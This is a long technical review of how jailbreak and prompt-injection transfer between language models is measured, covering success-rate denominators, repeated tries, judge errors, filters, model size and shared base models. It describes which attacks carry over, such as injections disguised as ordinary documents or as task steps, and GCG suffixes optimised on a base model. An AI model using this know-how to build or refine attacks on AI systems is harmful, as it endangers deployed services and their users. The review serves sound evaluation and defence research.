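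Qwen-2.5 14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o, but it was a good one only for some inputs. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple method based on shared words. On the other questions, it did so only 47% of the time. Chlenski and colleagues could not run the comparison on Claude or GPT-5 models, which don't reveal the probabilities it requires.

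## How transfer is measured, and why published rates disagree

Published rates of attack transfer disagree partly because researchers measure transfer differently. They choose which attacks to include, how many attempts to allow, who judges the replies, and whether to test a bare model or a finished product. Any of these choices can change the rate substantially.

### Which attacks go into the denominator

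Suppose someone prepares one attack for each of 100 harmful requests. On the surrogate, 60 of the attacks succeed, and 15 of those also succeed on the target. The other 40 fail on both models. The transfer rate is 15% if it is calculated over all 100 attacks, and 25% if it is calculated over only the 60 that succeeded on the surrogate.

Both figures are useful. An attacker can discard the 40 failures before contacting the target, so 25% is the share of the remaining inputs that will work. The 15% is the share of the original requests that the target will answer. The gap between the two figures grows when the attack is weak on the surrogate. If only 20 attacks had succeeded on the surrogate, the same 15 successes on the target would give a transfer rate of 75%, making a poor attack method look highly transferable.

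*Jailbreaking?* (2024) uses the narrower denominator, testing only prompts that had first succeeded on Vicuna. Of the prompts from GPTFuzzer, an older method, that met this condition, 90.79% transferred to the Chinese model GLM-4 and 14.37% to Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of denominator may matter little here, because Vicuna is so easy to attack that few prompts are excluded. It would matter much more with a surrogate that is harder to attack, such as Llama 2.

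Cai and colleagues require success on both models but divide by all the requests, and they average over several replies from the second model:

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} S_i\,T_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests and $b$ is the number of replies. $S_i$ is 1 if attack $i$ works on the first model, and $T_{ij}$ is 1 if it works in the second model's $j$-th reply. If the 15 transferable attacks in the example each worked in half of the second model's replies, this rate would be 7.5%.

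### One try or many

Chatbots usually generate their replies partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. Angell and colleagues note that some versions of GPT-4 gave varying replies even at the setting meant to remove this randomness.

When Cai and colleagues raised the number of replies from 1 to 35, their transfer rates changed little, as one would expect of an average. A rate based on the most harmful reply rises with more replies, because an attack that works in 5% of replies has a 40% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries.

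Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that unequal numbers of replies per request had distorted a comparison by Huang and colleagues. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot, GCG had an attack success rate of 31%, while a method that only varied the chatbot's sampling settings had 89%. But GCG got one reply per request, and the other method got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most harmful. With 392 replies, a request that has a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

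Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot 50 times each, with highly random sampling. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same chatbot, though with a different judge. A transfer test that allows many tries therefore needs a control with the same number of tries and no attack.

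Trying several attacks raises the rate in the same way. If four independent attacks each succeed on 15% of requests, the share of requests on which at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.15)^4 \approx 0.48.$$

Real attacks tend to succeed on the same requests, so the gain is usually smaller, as it was under the any-of-several rule in the 2023 results. The gain can still be large. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o and scored the replies from 0 to 1. Most jailbreaks averaged less than 0.2, and the best averaged 0.74. Picking the most effective jailbreak for each request gave an average of 0.95.

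### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The simplest judge is a program that searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This only measures whether the model refused, so a reply that contains none of these phrases counts as a success even if it doesn't help with the request.

Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT judge to measure both. A language model reads the original request and the reply, and decides whether the reply is a refusal. It then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the judge rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1. The final score is

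$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A vague but plausible answer with ratings of 2 and 4 would score 0.5, while a keyword search would count it as a full success.

To check the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies and took the median rating. The table shows how much higher several automatic judges' scores were, on average, than the human scores on the same 0-to-1 scale.

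| Judge | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 0.484 |
| PAIR's judge | 0.152 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | 0.013 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.012 |

The weak judges overstate success because many jailbreaks make a model less likely to refuse but also worse at answering. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and to harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers. For example, Yong and colleagues had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried it, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent.

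This error may be especially common with transferred attacks. A suffix tuned to one model can simply make another produce a confused reply, which often contains no refusal phrase.

Better judges still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of replies. StrongREJECT came second to a newer judge called JADES, agreeing with the human labels on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other. The JailbreakBench judge agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged as successes were real successes. Its overall agreement could still be high because most replies in that set were failures.

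*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic about judges. It collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, and found that four common judges did little better than chance. People labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the easy refusals. The result applies to the kind of replies that make up an attack success rate, and doesn't mean that judges do as badly on ordinary replies.

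Repeated tries also make it more likely that a judge's error is counted as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack, which can send up to 10,000 altered copies of each request, had the highest success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

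Judge errors matter most where real transfer is rare. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

$$\text{measured rate} = t\,a + f\,(1-a),$$

where $a$ is the true success rate, $t$ is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $f$ is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Suppose $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 10%. A true rate of 60% on the surrogate becomes 58%, which is close enough. A true rate of 5% on the target becomes 14%, nearly three times too high.

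A judge's errors can also differ from one model to another. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They advise researchers to report a judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack.

Tests of AI agents avoid some of this, since a program can check what the agent did, but the measured rate still depends on how success is defined. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In most scenarios the agent had to take a harmful action and also hide it from the user, which a judge model assessed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published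 rate is 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also satisfied the judge.

### Compliance without an attack, and filters around the model

Chu and colleagues' 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' rules, but even without a jailbreak, Vicuna-7B answered 52% of them and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot answered 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. They judged only one of ten requests about political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

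An attack on such requests will seem to transfer because both models would have answered anyway. Meade and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the success rate without the attack. In the example of 100 requests, if the target answers 10 unaltered, the attack has added only 5 percentage points. Subtraction is imperfect, since an attack can garble a request that the model would otherwise have answered. A cleaner solution is to remove requests that the models would answer anyway before testing, as Souly and colleagues did by keeping only requests that the leading models refused.

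Commercial services often add filters and extra instructions to the model, which lower the measured transfer rate. Cai and colleagues found that LlamaGuard 2, a safeguard classifier, caught 71.6% of the prompts that one automated attack had produced against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. If half of those prompts worked on the model alone, and the classifier caught working and failing prompts equally often, about 14% of them would get past the classifier and succeed.

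A few lines of text in the test scenario can make a large difference to the measured transfer rate. *CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, replayed attacks that people had made for other models. The scenario contained two written warnings against following injected instructions. Removing both raised the transfer rate from 7.0% to 25.4%, while keeping either one held it near 7.0%.

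Tests of whether two models share flaws should use the bare models, since a filter may stop an attack that would have worked on both. A low rate on a commercial product may therefore be weak evidence about the model inside it. But the rate for the full service is the better guide to what an attacker can achieve.

### Attacks chosen because they worked

Some attacks that succeed against a model once will fail when they are run again, because their first success was partly luck. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 attacks on a surrogate, once each. A hundred are good attacks that work 80% of the time, and the other 900 are poor ones that work 5% of the time. On average, 80 good attacks and 45 poor ones succeed. If the attacker runs these 125 successful attacks again on the same surrogate, only about 66 of them, or 53%, will succeed, although neither the model nor the attacks have changed.

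More generally, let $p$ be an attack's chance of success on the surrogate and $q$ its chance on the target. For attacks selected because they beat the surrogate once, the expected rates are

$$\text{rerun rate} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}, \qquad \text{transfer rate} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[pq]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

A transfer rate should therefore be compared with the rerun rate, not with 100%. If the rerun rate is 53%, a transfer rate of 25% means nearly half of the attacks' real effect carried over. If $p$ and $q$ are unrelated, the transfer rate equals the average of $q$, which is the rate the attacker would get without testing on the surrogate. A transfer rate is evidence of shared flaws only to the extent that it exceeds that average.

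Dziemian and colleagues reran a fixed set of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, including the ones those attacks had originally worked on. Many failed when repeated on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, at least 50% worked again, about the same rate as on some much weaker models.

The transfer rates were also much higher than the contest's own success rates, because every attack in the set had already succeeded against at least one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 8.5% in the contest and 45% on the selected set, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.5% and 2.5%. The set included attacks that had already succeeded against the model being tested, so these rates don't measure transfer alone.

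A published collection of attacks can also make transfer look rarer than it is. To limit misuse, Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Anyone who used this collection to measure transfer from Qwen to those closed models would therefore find almost none.

*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) tested a multi-turn attack that kept the replies of the source model, the one that produced the attack, in the conversation. The attack worked about as well on other models as on the source model.

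### Comparing rates across time

Companies replace closed models, so other researchers often can't repeat a test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left closed models out for this reason, and because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. A judge that runs on a company's servers can change too, so Souly and colleagues also released a small version of their judge that anyone can run.

New papers may also test old models. *TAO-Attack*, from March 2026, improves on GCG by penalising refusals and harmless answers during the search. The paper optimises its suffix on Vicuna-7B using 25 requests and collects one reply per test request. It checks the replies first for refusal phrases, then with GPT-4 Turbo, and finally by hand. The table compares TAO-Attack with two older methods.

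| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| I-GCG, a later variant | 30% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

For a single suffix and a strict judging procedure, 82% is a strong result, but the test included the 25 requests used to make the suffix. Every rate in the table is an even percentage, which would fit a test of 50 requests. If so, half of the test requests had been used to make the suffix, and the 8% on GPT-4 Turbo is four successes. The 95% confidence interval for four out of 50 runs from about 3% to 19%, so the differences among the three harder targets are only weak evidence that the suffix works better on one than another.

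All four targets were outdated by March 2026. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to write requests for another experiment but did not report attacking it. Their results show that a better search can greatly improve transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they are not evidence about the leading models of 2026.

Measuring a trend in transfer would require rerunning a fixed set of attacks on each new model, with the same judge and the same number of tries. It would also require fresh attacks, made with similar effort each time, because developers can train models against known ones. Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that GCG suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, and suspected that the latter two had been trained to resist them. Each result should include the model's exact version and date, since a product name can cover several versions.

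The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe comes closest to such a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. The organisers planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round, which keeps the test current. But unless they also repeat some of the old attacks, a lower success rate could mean harder scenarios instead of safer models.

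Error bars should account for where the attacks came from. For agents using software tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval this narrow seems to treat every attempt as independent, but a few skilled contestants had an outsized influence, and four of the five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across scenarios each came from a single person. Repeating the contest with other people could easily move the rate outside the interval. When the set of attacks is fixed, the uncertainty depends more on the number of requests. Souly and colleagues calculate that their 313 requests estimate a jailbreak's average score to within about 0.05, with 90% confidence.

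The 2023 jailbreak rates and the 2026 prompt-injection rates don't form one trend, because they were measured differently. GPT-4 complied with 46.9% of requests in 2023 under the any-of-several rule, with suffixes made on other models. The 2026 contest's rates, from 0.5% to 8.5%, are shares of individual attempts by people who could practise on the target itself and had to make an agent act. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate per attempt, 0.5%, but contestants still beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

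## Whether a larger size gap weakens transfer

Attackers usually search for attacks on small models because these take little compute to run, but the closed models they most want to attack are probably far larger. If transfer weakens as the size gap grows, the largest models have some protection against these attacks.

"Scale" can refer to the size of the surrogate, the size of the target, or the gap between them, which is the ratio of their parameter counts. These are hard to separate because

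$$\log(\text{gap}) = \log(\text{target size}) - \log(\text{surrogate size}).$$

When researchers use a single surrogate, doubling the target's size also doubles the size gap. To separate the effect of the gap from that of target size, researchers can attack in both directions between the same two models, or attack between models of equal size, which have no gap.

If models widely share the same flaws, the size gap should matter little. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* takes this position and warns that attackers can optimise universal attacks on open models of many sizes and use the same inputs on larger proprietary ones. If transfer is unreliable, attacks should often fail even across a small gap, because the target's safety training matters more than its size. If transfer follows similarity, the gap should matter only when it makes two models less alike. Angell and colleagues tested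 models of widely varying size but reported how transfer varied with similarity, not with the size gap.

### From 4 billion parameters to 235 billion

Hofer and colleagues took prompt injections that GCG had optimised on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested them unchanged on seven other models. Each injection had 15 optimised tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it. GCG optimised each single-task injection for one pairing of a user's request with an attacker's goal, and each universal injection for 18 pairings at once.

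The transfer test used 20 of these task pairs, with injections from four separate searches and six runs of each injection. The researchers chose pairs for which the search had found an injection that worked on Qwen3-4B at least sometimes. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's instruction.

| Model | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
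| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | under 2% | under 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | under 2% | under 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Hofer and colleagues describe the Qwen results as a gradual decline with size. Size grows 8 times from the 4-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion one, and about 7 times from there to the 235-billion one. If success fell at a steady rate with each doubling, the single-task rate on the 235-billion model would be about 10%. The measured rate was 24.4%, almost the same as on the 32-billion model. The universal rate fits a steady decline much better, with about 28% expected and 29.6% measured.

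Most of the single-task drop comes in the first step, which is a poor measure of the effect of size. The 61.3% is inflated because the researchers chose task pairs on which the attack had worked. Across all 80 task pairs, single-task injections succeeded on Qwen3-4B 23.0% of the time. Attacks also become less effective when moved to any other model, even one that is no larger. The researchers could have measured this loss with a second, separately trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but they did not include such a control.

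The size of the 235-billion model is also ambiguous. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token, and by that count it is smaller than Qwen3-32B. The thinking variant has the same number of parameters but was trained to reason at length before it answers. Its universal rate was 7.3 points lower than the ordinary version's, slightly more than the 6.4-point difference between the 32-billion and 235-billion models. With only 20 task pairs, either difference could be due to chance.

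Moving outside the Qwen family made a much bigger difference. Rates of 22% to 36% fell below 2% on three of the four outside models, including GPT-5-mini, which is presumably much smaller than GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the barrier is "family-specific rather than purely scale-dependent". That is a fair reading, but all four outside models were closed commercial ones, so stronger safety training could also explain the drop. Testing an open model of about 32 billion parameters from another developer would have been useful.

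### How much of the drop is due to GPT-5 itself

GPT-5 also resists attacks that don't need to transfer. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly on GPT-5, using its replies to improve the injections, the single-task version succeeded in 4.5% of attempts and the universal version in 4.7%. Both versions succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, or about ten times as often.

If GPT-5 were also ten times as hard as Qwen3-4B to attack with GCG's injections, the 23.0% single-task rate on Qwen3-4B would fall to about 2.3% on GPT-5, even if the injections transferred perfectly. The measured rate over the full set of tasks was under 1%. This comparison is rough because the two methods produce very different text, but it suggests that much of the drop comes from GPT-5's general robustness and only part from a failure to transfer.

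A persistent attacker can still compromise GPT-5 despite TAP's low success rates. Over four separate searches, universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs, and single-task TAP did so on about 14%.

The successful TAP attacks also differed between the two models. Qwen3-4B often obeyed injections that claimed authority and ordered it to drop the user's task, sometimes on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored these. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary documents, or presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required. An attacker who practised only on Qwen3-4B would have little reason to develop these subtler injections, because cruder ones already work. A capability gap could therefore weaken transfer by leading attackers to develop injections that the stronger model mostly ignores.

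Greater capability can also make a target easier to hijack. Hofer and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model resisted injections better than Qwen3-4B but was also worse at ordinary tasks. They suspect that it sometimes failed to follow the attacker's instructions for the same reason it failed to follow the user's. A larger model may be better both at spotting an injection and at carrying it out.

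### Attacks that worked best on a larger relative

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in another Qwen family. They started with 169 readable jailbreak prompts from a language model they had fine-tuned to write them, and optimised these on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Their method adjusts the numerical vectors that represent part of the prompt, then replaces each vector with the nearest real token, instead of swapping tokens one at a time. They ran two versions of the search side by side, one favouring solutions where small changes matter little and the other favouring sensitive ones.

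The table gives success rates on Qwen2.5 models. The last two columns average the two versions of the search. The rates cover all 169 prompts, including any that failed on the surrogate.

| Target | Initial prompts | Attacks made on the target itself | Attacks made on the 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.2% | 33.0% | 35.5% |
| 1.5B | 5.8% | 15.6% | 49.8% |
| 3B | 18.2% | 43.5% | 37.7% |
| 7B | 18.8% | 50.6% | 41.9% |
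| 14B | 16.4% | 60.0% | (surrogate) |
| 32B | 9.5% | 20.1% | 56.5% |

The attacks transferred best to the 32-billion model, the only target larger than the surrogate. That model is a little over twice the surrogate's size and the 7-billion model is half its size, so the two gaps are proportionally nearly equal, yet the transfer rates differ by almost 15 points. The paper gives no error bars, but with 169 prompts a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 7.5 points either way, so the difference between these two models is probably real. The differences among the 0.5-billion, 3-billion and 7-billion models may not be, and the 1.5-billion model does not fit any simple trend.

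Oddly, attacks made with the 32-billion model's own weights succeeded against it 20.1% of the time, while attacks from its smaller relative succeeded almost three times as often. The 1.5-billion model was also more vulnerable to transferred attacks than to attacks made with its own weights. The most likely explanation is that the search for attacks worked badly on these two models, not that they were robust. A developer who tested the 32-billion model only with attacks made with its own weights would have thought it much safer than it was.

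The same attacks showed no consistent effect of size in other families:

| Family | Success rate, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 37.9% (0.8B), 49.0% (4B), 60.6% (9B), 52.3% (27B), 54.7% (35B) |
| Vicuna | 64.8% (7B), 61.8% (13B), 58.7% (33B) |
| Yi | 56.3% (6B), 41.8% (34B) |
| Llama 3.2 | 50.2% (1B), 26.1% (3B), 24.0% (11B) |

Transfer mostly rose with size in Qwen3.5 and fell in the other three families. Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger model may be better at both understanding a complicated prompt and inferring its harmful intent. Either trend could result, depending on which ability improves faster, but they did not test this explanation.

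Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the hardest targets, with rates of 17.5% to 24.2% for Claude and 29.5% to 36.3% for GPT. Google's Gemini models ranged from 36.2% to 47.5%. The 3-billion and 11-billion Llama models were about as resistant as Claude, so a low rate doesn't require a huge model. Within the Claude 4.5 generation, the rate fell from Haiku (24.2%) to Sonnet (20.8%) to Opus (17.5%), which is the order of Anthropic's product tiers from cheapest to most capable. This would fit an effect of size, but the differences are small for 169 prompts, and the three models may also differ in safety training.

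Hofer and colleagues also attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a success rate below 2%. The two figures measure different things. Wu and colleagues sent readable jailbreaks to a chatbot, and their judge saw the reply but not the request. Hofer and colleagues sent mostly gibberish to an agent that had to take a specific action. The *JailBound* results also don't include the initial prompts' success rate on closed models, so some of the 20.8% may not be due to the attack on Qwen.

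### Attacking in both directions

*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) tested transfer in both directions between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Its method also adjusts vectors instead of tokens, but then has the model put the result into words, which produces fluent, harmless-looking suffixes. The test transferred only suffixes that had worked on the surrogate. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and its 200 test requests.

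| Direction | LARGO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| 7B to 13B | 11 of 84 (13.1%) | 4 of 78 (5.1%) |
| 13B to 7B | 32 of 102 (31.4%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |

LARGO's suffixes transferred more than twice as often from the larger model to the smaller one as in the reverse direction. The GCG counts show the same pattern but are too small to add much evidence. The size gap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference alone.

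The smaller model may be an easier target. Suffixes made on Phi-3, a 4-billion-parameter Microsoft model, also worked more often on the 7-billion-parameter Llama (12.0%) than on the 13-billion-parameter one (7.6%). But when Li and colleagues attacked the Llama models directly, LARGO worked slightly less often on the smaller one (42%) than on the larger one (51%).

Another possibility is that larger surrogates produce better attacks, but the evidence is mixed. Suffixes from the 13-billion-parameter Llama did better than those from the 7-billion-parameter one on Phi-3 (23.5% vs. 19.0%) but worse on Qwen2.5-14B (8.8% vs. 13.1%).

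The asymmetry might also have little to do with size. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than the other way, and described Llama 3.2 as the more aligned of the two. A suffix that defeats the more resistant model can often defeat the less resistant one too, whichever is larger.

When one model is about twice the size of the other, transfer has varied widely between model families. In 2023, GCG suffixes made on Vicuna-7B almost always worked on larger Vicuna models, while Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2.

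Attacks can also transfer across a much larger size gap. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) took the best attack on Llama-2-7B for each of 50 harmful requests and tried it on Llama-3.1-405B, a model 58 times as large and a generation newer. The success rate was high compared with the rate on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that suffixes from Llama-2-7B almost never worked on Llama-3.1-8B. The two papers used different attacks and judges, but together they show that transfer can fail across a small size gap and succeed across a very large one.

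### Models of equal size

When the surrogate and target are the same size, any effect of scale must come from how large they both are. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, made this comparison with small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Their models did arithmetic instead of processing language. Each prompt contained 40 examples of the form

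$$y_i = w \cdot x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is a list of 20 numbers and $w$ is a hidden list of weights that changes from prompt to prompt. From the examples, the model had to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The attacker altered $x_i$ in three of the examples to make the model output a chosen wrong number.

The researchers trained several copies of each model, using the same design and training method but different random starting weights. Attacks transferred easily between copies with three or six layers, but transfer weakened as the copies got larger. Attacks between models of different depths followed the same pattern, and those made on large models transferred poorly to every other size. Deeper models were not consistently harder to attack directly, so general robustness can't explain the failures.

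Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to solve the same problem in different ways, and so end up with different weaknesses. If this were also true of language models, transfer could become rarer as both surrogates and targets grow, even if the size gap between them closed. But they used a toy task, and their attacks were designed to produce one exact output, the kind of attack that also transferred worst between image models.

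Earlier experiments on image classifiers suggested the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found less transfer between two wide networks than between two simple ones when all were trained on adversarial images. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that attacks made on deeper networks tended to transfer less well to a fixed target. It advised against using deep surrogates, though it found exceptions and could not fully explain the pattern.

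In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested direct attacks on versions of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with half to twice the normal number of filters per layer, a roughly 16-fold range in parameter count. They measured robustness as accuracy on adversarial images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones. Robustness generally rose with size in networks trained on adversarial images, but peaked at an intermediate size in ordinary networks. This is similar to Kolter's view that chatbots become more robust through explicit training and not through growth alone.

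Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer only on images that had fooled the surrogate. Single-step attacks transferred between two copies of Inception v3 in 56% to 58% of cases, and from those copies to the larger Inception v4 in 47% to 51%. A multi-step attack aimed at an unlikely label transferred between the copies in only 13% to 15% of cases, and to Inception v4 in 9% to 10%. The choice of attack affected transfer far more than the move to a larger network did.

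### Size within a family, and in closed models

Within a family, a large size gap does not stop transfer. Roughly a quarter of GCG's injections worked on a Qwen3 model with 59 times as many parameters as the surrogate, and attacks on Qwen2.5 worked best on a larger target. Size may have some effect, but the direction varies by family, and the effect is usually smaller than the difference between families. These results count against the idea that a model is protected simply by being much larger than the open models available to attackers. They fit the similarity account reasonably well, although none of the experiments measured how similar the models were.

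Even models in the same family rarely differ only in size. The smaller ones may have learned from a larger one's outputs, and the developer may have given each model different safety training. A clean test would require training several models at each size, all with the same data and safety training, and using every model as both surrogate and target. It would also require attacking each target directly, to distinguish poor transfer from general robustness.

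Outside researchers can't run this test on closed models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their current models. These models also differ from open ones in training data, safety training and, in many cases, the filters around them. Wu and colleagues list several of these differences as possible reasons for the low rates on Claude and GPT models, but say their experiments don't isolate any of them. Only the developers could compare several sizes of the same closed model with everything else held fixed.

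## Whether shared base models and training data carry attacks across

Attacks often transfer within a model family, but models can be related in several ways. Two models may start from the same trained weights, or only come from the same company. One may have been trained on the other's answers. Nearly all models have also been trained on much of the same web text. Each of these links could cause attacks to transfer, and each would produce a different pattern of transfer.

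| What the models share | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Trained weights, later fine-tuned differently | Attacks made on the starting model beat attacks made on any other model, including others from the same company |
| A developer's data and training methods | Attacks transfer between a company's separately trained models better than to its rivals' models |
| One model's answers, used to train the other | Attacks made on the student work best on its own teacher, even if another company built it |
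| Public web text | Attacks transfer widely, with little preference for relatives |

### Fine-tuned copies of a known model

Many companies download an open model, fine-tune it on their own data and keep the result private. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an attacker who knows the starting model can attack the private version without querying it.

The researchers fine-tuned eight released chatbots, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. The resulting 40 models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests. The researchers ran GCG on the original models, using 100 requests from AdvBench. They calculated the transfer rate as the share of all attacks, including those that failed on the source model, that worked on both the source and the target.

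The table gives average success rates over the five descendants that the researchers made from each starting model. "Own base" means that GCG ran on the descendants' own starting model.

| Descendants of | GCG on the descendant itself | GCG on its own base | GCG on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
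| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% |

Attacks made on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B worked far better on Llama-2-7B's own descendants than on any other group. For the other seven groups, attacks made on the model's own base succeeded 21.5% of the time on average, compared with 9.2% for attacks from the Llama-Vicuna pair. DeepSeek was the exception, as attacks from its own base did no better than those from the pair. Tan and colleagues also tested attacks from each starting model on every group of descendants and found that attacks from a model's own base generally worked better.

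The two lowest rates in the table are for descendants of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, which come from the same developer as Llama-2-7B. In this test, then, sharing a developer did not help attacks transfer the way sharing weights did. The two descendants are also harder to attack directly, but that can't explain rates close to zero, because attacks built on their own base models succeeded much more often.

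Only some of the attacks on a base model also worked on models fine-tuned from it. GCG succeeded on 45% of requests to the original Llama-2-7B, and 24.4% also worked on an average descendant, a little over half of the successful attacks. Across the eight starting models, this share ranges from about 36% to 56%. Fine-tuning changed the models enough that many of the original strings stopped working, as one would expect if GCG overfits to its surrogate. It did not make them more robust, since the descendants were about as easy to attack directly as their bases.

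### Why some attacks survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights to reduce errors on new examples. Reducing errors on programming or arithmetic examples requires little change to how the model recognises or refuses harmful requests. Much of its internal processing therefore stays the same, including whatever an attack exploits.

A simple approximation suggests which attacks should survive. Let $m(x,\theta)$ measure how strongly a model with weights $\theta$ favours complying with input $x$ over refusing, so that an attack works when $m$ is positive. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta$, then

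$$m(x,\theta+\Delta) \approx m(x,\theta) + \nabla_\theta m(x,\theta)\cdot\Delta.$$

If fine-tuning lowers the margin $m$ by 1, an attack with a margin of 3 on the base model still works, but one with a margin of 0.5 fails. Attacks that barely work on the base model should therefore fail first.

Tan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the starting models' internal activations to predict which attacks would also work on a fine-tuned descendant. For Llama-2-7B, it was right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards, even for a descendant left out of its training data. The classifier used only the starting model's activations, so some of what determines whether an attack survives fine-tuning is already present beforehand.

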